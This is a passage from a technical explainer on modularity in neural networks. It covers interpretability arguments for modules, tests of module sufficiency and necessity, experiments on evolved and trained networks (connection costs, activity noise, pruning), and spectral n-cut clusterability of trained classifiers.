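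In some layers, splitting the units into modules does not change the maximum number of regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses Zaslavsky's theorem that n units acting on d inputs make at most as many regions as there are ways to choose up to d of the n units. This maximum is far below 2ⁿ when n is much larger than d, but it equals 2ⁿ when there are at least as many inputs as units. A layer of twenty units with twenty inputs can therefore have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions. Two modules with ten units and ten inputs each can together have the same number, 1,024 × 1,024, but the reader only has to inspect 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048.

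The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to understand. Pascanu and colleagues make a similar point about deep networks, where later layers repeat the same computation on all the regions that an early layer maps to the same values. A deep network can thus have a huge number of regions whose linear functions are closely related. The paper describes the functions such networks compute as complicated-looking, but with structure that the network can compress into its parameters. Modules are another form of compressible structure.

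The combining layers add more regions. If they contain ten ReLU units that take the two module outputs as input, those units alone can divide the space of output pairs into up to 56 regions. The reader has to inspect these as well as the six formulas for the modules.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that a modular layer can represent far fewer features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and here too they count each module separately and add the counts. This total is correct for features that lie entirely inside one module. But the layer has as many units as before, and their joint activity can still vary in as many dimensions, so the layer can still represent as many features. Again, modularity reduces the work only for a reader who can search one module at a time.

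### Reading and repairing one part at a time

The engineering case for modularity also applies to neural networks, and the usual comparison is with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The parameters correspond to the program's binary code, and the architecture corresponds to the machine that runs it. If a program consists of short functions with clear inputs and outputs, a programmer can understand one function without reading the rest.

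Working software isn't always built from independent parts, however. One function in the database MySQL is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables, although it runs during almost every search of the database and programmers have been improving it for about twenty years.

Even a well-separated module can be opaque inside. Suppose a network adds two handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and recognises each digit in a separate module. The layers that combine the results need a table of only 100 rows, one for each pair of digits. But a digit module takes 784 pixels as input, so even in pure black and white its table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, a number with 237 digits. Without the split, the number of rows would have 473 digits, but nobody could read either table. The split reduces the problem of explaining a network that adds digits to that of explaining one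 that recognises them. This is progress, but understanding a digit recogniser still requires some other method.

Separate parts are also easier to test. In the eight-pixel example, a tester who can observe the interface can check both modules on the same images. Seventeen images are enough to cover all 16 left halves, all 16 right halves and the four pairs of messages, provided each module outputs only two values. A tester who sees only the final answer and knows nothing about the structure needs all 256 images.

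Mistakes are also easier to trace. Suppose the left module misses an object consisting of a single lit pixel in the bottom right corner. One row of its table is wrong, but the network gives the wrong answer for all 15 images that pair this left half with a right half containing an object. These look like 15 separate errors in the full table, but the modular description has only one to correct, and correcting it can't affect the right module. The reader then has to recheck only the left module's 16 rows, as long as its two output values keep their meaning. If retraining swaps those values, so that 1 now means a blank half, the combining layers will give wrong answers until someone adjusts them too.

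Some researchers think interfaces are the best place to start reading a network. Parts that work together need a consistent format for the values they exchange. A reader who has worked out the format can interpret every value that passes through the interface, not just those in a few examples, and can change the network's behaviour predictably by replacing one. This is a good reason to look for narrow interfaces, but a reader may decode only part of what an interface carries. In the earlier example, a value between 0.8 and 1.3 means the left half contains an object, but the exact value could also identify which of the fifteen possible objects it is. If the combining layers use that information, a reader who treats the value as a single bit will sometimes be wrong.

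### Why training need not produce modules

These benefits help the person studying the network, but training does not reward a network for being easy to understand. In a brain, long connections take more material and energy than short ones, which may encourage nearby neurons to form modules. A fully connected layer has no such pressure, because every unit is already connected to every unit in the layer below, and a weight takes the same amount of computation whether or not it connects two groups. The previous section also showed that solutions that mix their inputs are far more common than solutions that keep them separate.

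One argument for expecting networks to become modular is that several small problems should be easier to learn than one large one. But ordinary training adjusts all the weights to lower a single loss, with no separate signal for each part. If one module works well and another works badly, a change that lowers the overall loss may make the good module worse. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained networks become modular.

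Proposing modules in a trained network means making a claim that could be false. A search for groups of neurons always returns some groups, and plausible labels for them are easy to find. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's internal workings. Räuker and colleagues say that researchers mistaking hypotheses for conclusions is a pervasive problem, and they judge that methods for dividing trained networks into modules have had very limited success. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, which they can't do in brains or economies, so they can test claims about a network's parts very strictly.

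### Modules, features and circuits

Much recent work in interpretability uses units smaller than modules. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that much attention has gone into extracting features from a model's internal activity. In the eight-pixel network, "there is an object on the left" is a feature. Someone who finds this feature knows what one number means, but not how the network computes it from the pixels or what the later layers do with it.

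Features can also interact, and a list of them does not show which ones do. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. If the features fall into ten independent modules of a hundred each, only 49,500 pairs lie inside a module, and the reader can leave the rest until the modules' outputs are combined. Modules therefore complement features, which give the values meaning, by limiting which features the reader has to consider together.

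A circuit explains only one behaviour. Räuker and colleagues say that studying single circuits is much simpler than analysing an entire partition of a network, because the researcher can ignore the rest of the network. They add that many of the successes of this approach so far involved toy models and intensive work by human experts. To explain why the eight-pixel network answers "yes" when only the top left and top right pixels are lit, a researcher might identify a circuit with one path from each of these pixels to the combining layers. This circuit would pass through both modules but would not explain how the network processes the other six pixels.

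A circuit is thus better for answering a question about one behaviour. Understanding what a network might do in general would require many circuits, which may overlap and affect one another. A division into modules assigns each unit to one part and shows where the parts interact, but it is harder to find and may not exist.

### What a useful module must satisfy

A useful module must be both sufficient and necessary for its job, and it must have a narrow interface. The reader's description of it must also correctly predict the effects of intervening on the network. Golechha and colleagues test sufficiency by ablating all the other modules, and necessity by ablating only the module itself. In one classifier of small photographs, a single module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

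Both tests can mislead when a task needs several modules at once. In the object task, zero means that a half is blank, so setting the right module to zero makes the network answer "no" to every image. The left module then looks insufficient, although it does its own job perfectly. Setting the left module to zero instead produces the same answers, including the same 15 × 15 = 225 errors, so the answers do not show which module handles which half.

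Testing the module's own output is more informative. The left module is sufficient if it produces the correct message for every left half, whatever the right half contains. It is necessary if nothing else in the network supplies the same message. Suppose a second group of units also detects objects on the left, and the combining layers need only one of the two groups. Switching off one group would not change the answers, though a reader who knew only about that group would expect it to. To find such a backup, a researcher has to switch off groups together as well as one at a time.

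The interface should be narrow compared with the module's input, because that narrowness reduced the row counts. The relevant measure of width is the number of different messages the combining layers actually distinguish.

Geiger and colleagues test predictions under intervention using interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one image but replaces some internal values with those from a run on another image. Suppose the first image has a blank left half and an object on the right, so the answer is "no". The second image has an object on the left. If the left module's output means "object on the left", then copying it from the second run into the first should change the answer to "yes". The share of such predictions that are correct measures how closely the simplified description fits the network.

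This score should be compared with what someone could get by guessing. If the researcher picks pairs of images at random, the correct prediction after the swap is "yes" in 225 of 256 cases, so someone who knows nothing about the modules could be right 88% of the time by always predicting "yes". The researcher should therefore include plenty of swaps that ought to change the answer and plenty that ought to leave a "no" in place.

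Räuker and colleagues caution that such tests support an interpretation only for the kind of data they used. Even in a perfectly separated network, the left module's output may stop meaning "object" on images unlike those tested.

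## Experiments on tasks built from separate parts

One way to test whether networks become modular is to build a task from known parts, let a network learn it, and check whether the network has the same parts. Early experiments of this kind evolved networks instead of training them in the ordinary way. A program copied the networks that performed best, randomly changed a few connections in the copies, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

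### The eight-pixel retina

The best-known task uses a "retina" of eight black-and-white pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The network has to answer whether both halves contain an object. On each side, 8 of the 16 possible patterns count as objects (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019, *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*), whereas any lit pixel counted in the examples of the previous sections. As before, each half only has to contribute one bit. The correct answer is "yes" for 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 images, so a network that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time.

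Simulated evolution nevertheless tends to produce networks that mix the two halves. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts from a modular network soon loses its modules, because there are so many possible connections between modules that at least one almost always improves performance.

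Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, obtained modules by changing the goal during evolution. The goals shared the same sub-problems but combined them differently. For example, the task might switch between detecting whether both sides contain an object and detecting whether either side does. After a switch, a network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the part that combines their outputs. The forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* gives the interval between switches as 20 generations. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that the effect appears only at certain switching frequencies and can fail to appear in other types of network.

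Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized connections instead. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden units placed to make this sum as small as possible. They evolved 50 populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, selecting only for correct answers. In another 50 populations, the penalty also counted in about a quarter of the comparisons between networks. The networks had at most 8, 4 and 2 units in their three hidden layers, and every weight was −2, −1, 1 or 2.

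| | Selected for performance only | Selected for performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs where the best split of the network separates left pixels from right pixels | 0% | 56% |
| Runs where one unit solves the left problem and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
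| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

To see why selecting for performance alone did not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and Q. They found networks with perfect scores across the whole range, so selecting for performance does not favour modular networks. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, those with lower costs tended to have higher Q. The modules did not depend on the left pixels being close together. Q was still 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the pixels' positions, and counting connections gave similar results to measuring their lengths. Making deletions of connections ten times as common as additions did not produce modules, so selection against connections was necessary.

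A connection cost also raises Q when the task has no separate parts. Clune and colleagues showed this with a task in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were lit, which requires information from the whole retina. With the cost, Q was lower than on the ordinary retina task but still clearly higher than without it. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that a network has found the parts of its task. The split between left and right pixels is better evidence, but it appeared in only a little over half of the runs.

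A network that has one unit for each half can adapt quickly because it can switch between the tasks by changing only the output unit's bias. Suppose each of the two units outputs 1 if its half contains an object and −1 otherwise. The output unit adds these two numbers to its bias and outputs "yes" if the total is at least zero. With a bias of −1, the total is 1 for two objects, −1 for one and −3 for none, so the output is "yes" only when both halves contain an object. With a bias of 1, the totals are 3, 1 and −1, so an object in either half is enough.

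The comparison does not isolate the effect of modules, though. All the networks compared had perfect scores before the switch, but those evolved under a connection cost also had fewer units and connections, and the cost still applied after the switch. Smaller networks have fewer parameters to optimise, which might explain some of the difference.

### Noise that grows with activity

Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, not evolution. Qian and colleagues tested whether it can produce modules on the four-function task described earlier, this time without building any into the network. Each of four outputs had to be a different nonlinear function of one input, with the inputs drawn at random between −2 and 2. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units. A fully separated solution would be four small networks side by side.

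The researchers added random noise to the activity of every hidden unit during training. For a unit with activity h, the noise had variance

σ² × |h|ᵅ,

where σ was 0.1 and the exponent α controlled how fast the noise grew with activity. At α = 0, every unit gets the same amount of noise. At α = 1 the variance is proportional to the activity, which resembles the variability of some real neurons, and at α = 2 the typical size of the noise is a fixed percentage of the activity. A unit with an activity of 4, for example, gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 for α = 0, 1 or 2.

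Qian and colleagues counted the modules by comparing which inputs the units in each layer use. For every pair of units in a layer, they measured how similar the absolute values of the incoming weights were, then built a matrix called a graph Laplacian from these similarities. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates how many groups of units share almost no inputs with each other. A network with four modules should have four eigenvalues near zero and a much larger fifth.

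At α = 0 the network stayed mixed, as it did without noise. At α = 1 and α = 2 it separated into four modules. The units' activation function also mattered. In a control experiment, a purely linear network that only had to copy its four inputs to its outputs stayed mixed under noise with α = 2.

Noise also made learning harder. In small networks, more noise led to clearer modules but larger errors, even when the researchers switched the noise off for testing. They chose σ = 0.1 because it roughly balanced the two effects.

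### From noise to a penalty on weights and activity

The effect of the noise can be worked out for a network with one hidden layer. Let hⱼ be the activity of hidden unit j, ηⱼ its noise, and wᵢⱼ the weight from that unit to output i. The noise shifts output i by the sum of wᵢⱼηⱼ over all hidden units. The units' noise is independent and averages zero, so when we square the sum and take the average, every product of two different units' noise vanishes. Only the squares remain:

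average squared error from noise = σ² Σ wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|ᵅ, summed over all i and j.

If the loss is the squared error, training with noise therefore minimises the usual loss plus this term. One can instead add the term directly as a regulariser, without the noise. Qian and colleagues call it the weighted-activity regulariser, because it multiplies each unit's activity by the strength of its outgoing weights. For deeper networks, they add one such term per layer and ignore what happens to the noise in later layers. Despite this approximation, the regulariser separated the four-function network just as the noise had.

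At α = 0, the activity drops out of the formula, leaving the sum of the squared weights. Penalising this sum is ordinary weight decay, or L2 regularisation. It does not separate inputs, because a network that mixes them can have the same penalty as one that keeps them apart. Suppose a and b are independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network copies them to two outputs through two hidden units. A separated network holds a in one unit and b in the other, while a mixed network holds (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Each hidden unit in the separated network has one outgoing weight of size 1. Each one in the mixed network has two of size 1/√2, whose squares also add up to 1.

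| Penalty | Separated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared outgoing weights (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted activity with α = 2, linear units | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted activity with α = 2, ReLU units | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The first row holds for any rotation of the hidden activity, since rotation does not change the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay therefore favours neither solution, and mixed solutions are far more common. With linear units, the regulariser with α = 2 favours neither solution, because the squares of the two mixed activities also sum to a² + b².

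The ReLU breaks this tie in favor of the separated units. As in the earlier example, the second mixed unit needs an added constant, here 1/√2, to keep it from going negative, and this constant raises its average squared activity. The separated units need no constant because they never go negative.

Qian and colleagues could not derive an exact formula for nonlinear networks, so they used an approximation. It suggested that the effect would be weaker for units whose output levels off at high activity, such as tanh units. In simulations, networks with tanh or sigmoid units were indeed less clearly separated than networks with ReLU units.

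Linear networks can become modular when only one input is nonzero at a time and α = 1. If that input is a, the penalty is a for the separated network and about 1.41a for the mixed one, where each of two units adds a/√2. Linear networks trained on such inputs with α = 1 noise did become modular, as this calculation predicts. But whether a penalty favours modules can depend on the data. If a and b are always equal, the penalty is 2a for the separated network and about 1.41a for the mixed one.

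Penalising activity without the weights also produced modules, but it switched some units off permanently. The weighted version avoids this because it barely penalises a unit with weak outgoing weights, so the unit can become active again. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, produced modules as well. Silencing a unit with activity h causes an error of h, so the variance of this noise grows with h², as it does at α = 2.

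*Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* also names dropout as a cause of modules, but explains it by redundancy, since a network whose units often fail needs parts that can replace each other. It names weight decay too, on the grounds that penalising weights amounts to penalising connections, but this conflicts with the results on the four-function task. Weight decay shrinks large weights much more than small ones, so it can replace one strong connection with several weak ones, whereas Clune and colleagues penalised every connection that existed. Weight decay may still raise a clustering score in some networks, but a higher score doesn't mean that the network has separated the inputs of a task.

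### Mixing only where the task requires it

Qian and colleagues also gave their networks tasks that require some mixing. When they rotated two of the inputs before applying the four functions, the network mixed those inputs in the first layer and kept four modules afterwards. In the opposite version, the network had to compute the four functions separately and then rotate two of the results. When trained with the weighted-activity regulariser, it kept four modules up to the last layer of weights and mixed the two results only there.

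The second version is close to the central case of early modules followed by combining layers. Training a fully connected network produced this arrangement even though nothing specified which inputs belonged together or where to combine them. However, the combining step was only a rotation, so the last layer didn't need to compute anything nonlinear. A task like summing two digits needs more complicated combining layers, where mixing could begin earlier than necessary.

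Finding the modules took a lot of data. Qian and colleagues varied the number of inputs, D, and measured how many training examples a network needed before it separated. The number grew exponentially with D. They explain this by what the network has to learn. To find out that the first output does not depend on the second input, it needs examples close enough together to reveal the slope of the function in each direction. If the inputs range over a cube with sides of length L, and the functions are nearly straight within small cubes with sides of length d, each small cube must contain at least D examples. The total is then roughly

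N ≈ βD × (L/d)ᴰ,

where β is a factor above 1 that allows for the functions not being perfectly straight. If L/d is 4 and we leave out β, this gives 32 examples for two inputs, 1,024 for four and 524,288 for eight. A learner that knew the parts in advance could treat the task as D separate one-input problems and learn all of them from the same small set of examples.

At this rate, no realistic dataset would be large enough for inputs with hundreds of pixels. But the estimate assumes that the inputs fill the whole cube evenly and that the learner can represent any function. Photographs cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and convolutional networks have built-in restrictions that reduce what they have to learn. The concern therefore applies more to fully connected networks than to image classifiers.

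### Robustness and extrapolation

Separated networks should cope better with noise, because mixing spreads errors between outputs, as shown earlier. To test this, Qian and colleagues trained some networks with the weighted-activity regulariser and others with weight decay, all without noise, and then tested them with noise. Given enough training examples, the networks trained with the weighted-activity regulariser made smaller errors, and this advantage appeared at about the same number of examples as the modules did. This suggests that the modules contribute, but some of the advantage could come directly from the regulariser, which penalises the errors that noise causes. Comparing modular and mixed networks with equal penalties would be a stronger test.

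Modules can also help a network give correct answers outside the range of its training data. In the experiment with the bell-shaped function, networks with a built-in module for each input usually extended the function correctly to combinations of signs they had never seen. Qian and colleagues trained two other designs on the same data. One was fully connected throughout, and the other had the same narrow layer as the modular network but a fully connected first hidden layer. Both fit the training data but did much worse on the unseen combinations. The modular network's advantage therefore depended on keeping the inputs separate before the narrow layer, since the narrow layer alone was not enough.

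The researchers then varied how much of the input range the training data covered. The modular networks usually found the right function once the data covered half of the range, but the other two designs came close only when it covered nearly all of it. The modular networks also did better on functions built from random waves, where the training data came from scattered patches. All these functions had the form F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)), which matches the modular design exactly. The same modules would give no such advantage on a function that combines both inputs from the start.

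### Which variables get their own neurons

In the small example with a and b, mixing was inefficient because ReLU units had to add a constant to stay above zero. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into an exact condition in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They study how a group of neurons should encode several variables, called sources, to use as little energy as possible when activity can't be negative. Energy here means the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. The neurons are linear, and a linear readout must be able to recover every source exactly. The code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

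Consider two sources s₁ and s₂ that both average zero. A mixed neuron has the activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, where b is the smallest constant that keeps it from going negative. One could replace it with two neurons, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂, each with its own smallest constant. When we write out the average squared activity of both versions, the terms for the variance of each source cancel. Two neurons use less energy than one if

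b² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(s₁, s₂) > b₁² + b₂²,

where cov is the covariance, which is positive if the sources tend to rise together. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best code is modular exactly when this inequality holds for every choice of weights (after reversing the sign of any source whose lowest value is further from its average than its highest). With more than two sources, each pair contributes a covariance term.

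The constants depend on the sources' extreme values. Suppose both sources range from −1 to 1, are uncorrelated, and have weights of 1, so that b₁ and b₂ are both 1. If the sources sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed neuron needs b = 2. Separate neurons then use less energy, because b² = 4 is more than b₁² + b₂² = 2. Now suppose all four corners of the square of possible values are removed, so that the sources never reach their extremes together and the lowest value of their sum is −1.3. The mixed neuron then needs only b = 1.3, and mixing uses less energy because b² = 1.69 is less than 2. The two options use the same energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

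Earlier work had shown that statistically independent sources lead to modular codes. The new condition is weaker, because sources can be correlated and still get their own neurons, provided all combinations of extreme values occur. Dorrell and colleagues also confirmed that single data points can matter, since removing one point near a corner in one dataset changed the best code from modular to mixed.

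The theorem covers only linear neurons, but the researchers found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had a single lit pixel, and a ReLU network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. The hidden units separated "which region" from "which position" only with penalties on activity and weights. Removing corners of the table of region and position combinations, such as images with the highest region number and the highest position number, made the units mix the two. Removing the table's diagonal did not, although it also made the two variables dependent. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing corners.

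The other tasks in this section include all the combinations that the condition requires. Evolution on the retina task used all 256 images, and Qian and colleagues drew their four inputs independently over the full range. Natural data may lack some of these combinations. If certain extreme values on the left of a photograph never occur with certain extreme values on the right, a network that saves energy may do better to encode both sides in the same neurons. However, the theory covers only which variables a neuron encodes, not whether the connections between several layers form separate paths.

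### Recovering known sub-functions by pruning

Another approach is to train a network on a task as usual and then remove everything it does not need. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) did this in *Neural Sculpting* with Boolean functions, which take and return only zeros and ones. They built each function from AND, OR and NOT, so they knew which sub-functions it contained and how these fit together.

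Patil and colleagues first checked networks with all their connections intact. In one task, two of the four outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the last two inputs. To measure how strongly an input was connected to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. Paths between related inputs and outputs were significantly stronger than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three hidden layers, at any width. These deeper networks answered every case correctly, so the effects of the unrelated inputs must have cancelled or been too weak to change an answer. All of this training used weight decay, so the results agree with Qian and colleagues' finding that weight decay does not reliably separate inputs.

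A second task tested whether networks share intermediate results. Three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second were enough to compute all sixteen outputs. Trained networks with wider layers distributed the computation across nearly all their units.

Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained. When accuracy fell, they went back one step and removed fewer weights at a time, until they could not remove even one without losing accuracy. This separated the inputs in the first task. In the second task, it usually revealed the two shared units in the second hidden layer but not the three in the first, possibly because removing weights from all units left none with enough connections to compute the shared results. The researchers therefore removed whole units first, starting with those whose removal they estimated would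 raise the loss least, and then removed individual weights. Networks pruned in this order matched the structure of both tasks.

One method finds modules in a pruned network by grouping the units of a layer that lead to the same later units, then merging groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them. The experiments used 36 trained networks for each of several Boolean functions. The method usually found the right sub-functions if the network had more layers than the function had levels. In shallower networks, sub-functions from different levels merged into one. The method was also less reliable when two sub-functions shared more of their inputs, or when fewer outputs used a sub-function.

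Patil and colleagues also used pairs of handwritten digits. When the network had ten outputs for the first digit and ten for the second, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks. No output in this task depends on both digits, so the network doesn't need layers to combine them. In a harder task, the network received two digits from 0 to 7 and had to compute three Boolean functions of their binary codes. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found a separate module for each digit only in deeper networks. Units in the middle layers often ended up in a single group, even though the networks were at least 98% accurate. The method therefore worked worst in the layers an analyst would need to study to see how the network combines the two digits.

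The dense networks in the first task mixed their inputs and processed them separately only after pruning and retraining. Pruning can therefore reveal how a task divides into parts, but it does not show that the original network has those parts.

### Tasks without a known division

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the task's parts before they looked at the network. Clune and colleagues checked whether the left and right pixels were in different groups, and Qian and colleagues measured the gap after the fourth eigenvalue because the task had four parts. Patil and colleagues counted a trial as a success when it recovered a known sub-function, and they used different thresholds for grouping units in the Boolean tasks and the digit tasks. A researcher who doesn't know the parts can't check the modules this way, and a different threshold may give different modules.

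Ellefsen and colleagues tested what happens when the division is less obvious. They evolved networks with an extra reward for matching a division that a person had suggested. This worked well on the retina task, where the suggestion was to separate left from right. It did not help on a task where a robot had to learn to move and the suggestion was to group the network's outputs by the direction of the movement they controlled. Rewarding populations for containing many different divisions worked better, and it even improved performance on a version of the retina task with randomly chosen target images, which has no useful division. Better performance under pressure to form modules therefore does not prove that the task has separate parts.

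The networks were also small. A retina network had at most 23 units, including its inputs and output, and the network for the four-function task had 96 hidden units. The largest digit networks had 1,568 units in each hidden layer, but their inputs were two unrelated images placed side by side, unlike the correlated halves of a photograph.

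## Clusters in the weights of trained networks

Researchers can search a trained network's weights for modules without knowing the parts of its task. Filan and colleagues did this in 2021 for a few hundred small image classifiers and six large ones.

### The n-cut

Their score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, one divides the weight of the edges that leave the group by the total weight of the edge ends attached to its nodes, then adds up the results:

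n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total edge weight at the group's nodes), summed over the groups

A low n-cut means the groups are easy to separate. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has 7 edge ends, one of which belongs to the joining edge. The n-cut is therefore 2 × 1/7, or about 0.29. If the node at one end of the joining edge moves into the other triangle's group, the groups have 4 and 10 edge ends and two edges run between them, so the n-cut rises to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7.

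The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. Rejoining the edges at random, as in the derivation of Q, gives a baseline for judging whether an n-cut is high. A group with a fraction a of the edge ends then keeps about that fraction of its edge weight and loses about 1 − a. The fractions a add up to 1 across the groups, so k groups have an n-cut of about k − 1. Filan and colleagues divided most networks into 12 clusters, which gives a baseline of about 11.

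### Spectral clustering step by step

The fully connected networks in the study have 1,818 units, too many to try every way of dividing them, and no known algorithm quickly finds the lowest n-cut for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains why this works.

We can compute the n-cut by giving every node in the left triangle the number 1 and every node in the right triangle the number −1. The numerator is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's weight times the squared difference between the numbers at its ends. Only the bridge connects nodes with different numbers, so this sum is 2² = 4. The denominator is the sum, over all nodes, of the node's degree times its number squared, which is 14. Their ratio, 4/14, is the n-cut. For any division into two groups, some pair of numbers makes this ratio equal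 the n-cut, so the best division is also the best way to assign two numbers to the nodes.

The easier problem allows each node to have any number, as long as the numbers multiplied by the degrees add up to zero. (Without this condition, giving every node the same number would make the ratio zero.) Linear algebra solves this problem exactly. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the matrix with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal. The matrix L = D − A is the graph Laplacian, and the candidate solutions u satisfy

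L u = λ D u,

where the eigenvalue λ equals the ratio. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because all the numbers can be equal, so one takes the next smallest. For the two triangles it is about 0.205. The nodes on the left get 1, 1 and 0.59, and those on the right get −0.59, −1 and −1. The two ends of the bridge have less extreme numbers, but the signs still separate the triangles.

To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k solutions with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each node k numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. A standard method called k-means then groups the points. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. The result depends on where the centres start and may not have the lowest possible n-cut, so a high n-cut does not prove that a network has no good division.

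The method can also return a very low n-cut for a network that it has barely divided. If a graph consists of separate pieces, giving each piece its own number adds no penalty, because no edge joins two different numbers. Von Luxburg proves that there are as many zero eigenvalues as pieces, whatever their size. If a network contains eleven pairs of neurons in which each neuron connects only to its partner, the twelve clusters can be these pairs and the rest of the network, with an n-cut of 0. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero when they trained with weight decay, apparently because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so their averages exclude these cases.

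### The shuffle baseline

Uneven weights make a network easier to cluster even if they are placed at random. If most weights are zero, for example, some groups of units will have few connections to the rest by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly rearranged the weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros but destroys any pattern in which units they connect. They made 50 shuffled versions of each trained network and clustered them in the same way as the original.

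Absolute clusterability is a network's n-cut, and relative clusterability is how that n-cut compares with the n-cuts of shuffled copies of the network. A network with randomly arranged weights would have a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies only about once in 51 tries.

The baseline also corrects for the order of the layers, which can produce a good score by itself, as it can for Q. When the researchers used two clusters instead of 12, pruned networks had n-cuts between about 0.31 and 0.33, but none of the 40 networks beat all its shuffles. The layer sizes may explain this result. If weights had the same average size in every layer, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. Shuffling within layers does not change the total weight between two layers, so the shuffled networks can be cut equally well in the same place. Filan and colleagues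 conclude only that their findings hold if the number of clusters is not too small.

### Fully connected classifiers

The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. After training, the researchers gradually pruned the networks until 90% of the weights were zero, while continuing to train them. The table gives averages over five networks trained on digits. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

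| Training | Pruned? | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Weight decay | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Standard | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Weight decay | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
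| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Without a penalty on the weights, every network was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, and the same was true for the clothing data. But the differences are small. In the standard unpruned networks, an average of 83.5% of a cluster's edge weight leaves it, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled versions. With dropout and pruning, the figures are 70% and 77%.

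Most of the effect of pruning comes from having more zero weights. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98. The researchers also tried shuffling only the nonzero weights, which left the pattern of connections intact. This gave lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffling, but they were still higher than those of the trained networks. Both the choice of connections that survive pruning and the sizes of their weights therefore contribute to the trained networks' low n-cuts.

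The effect of dropout was unexpected. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, notes that dropout should make a network less clusterable, because a unit that cannot rely on any single input should spread its weights over many. It also calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The L1 penalty gave the strangest results. After pruning, the trained networks stayed at an n-cut of about 10, while the shuffled networks had an n-cut of only 2.72. This is probably because the penalty leaves few weights far from zero. In a trained network, these weights have to form paths from the pixels to the outputs, but shuffling scatters them into loosely connected fragments. A shuffled network can therefore have a low n-cut because shuffling has broken those paths.

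A network can be more clusterable than its shuffles even if its task has no parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Their n-cut averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles, a larger gap than in the standard digit classifiers. Relative clusterability thus shows that a network has learned something, but is weak evidence about whether the task has parts.

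### Convolutional networks

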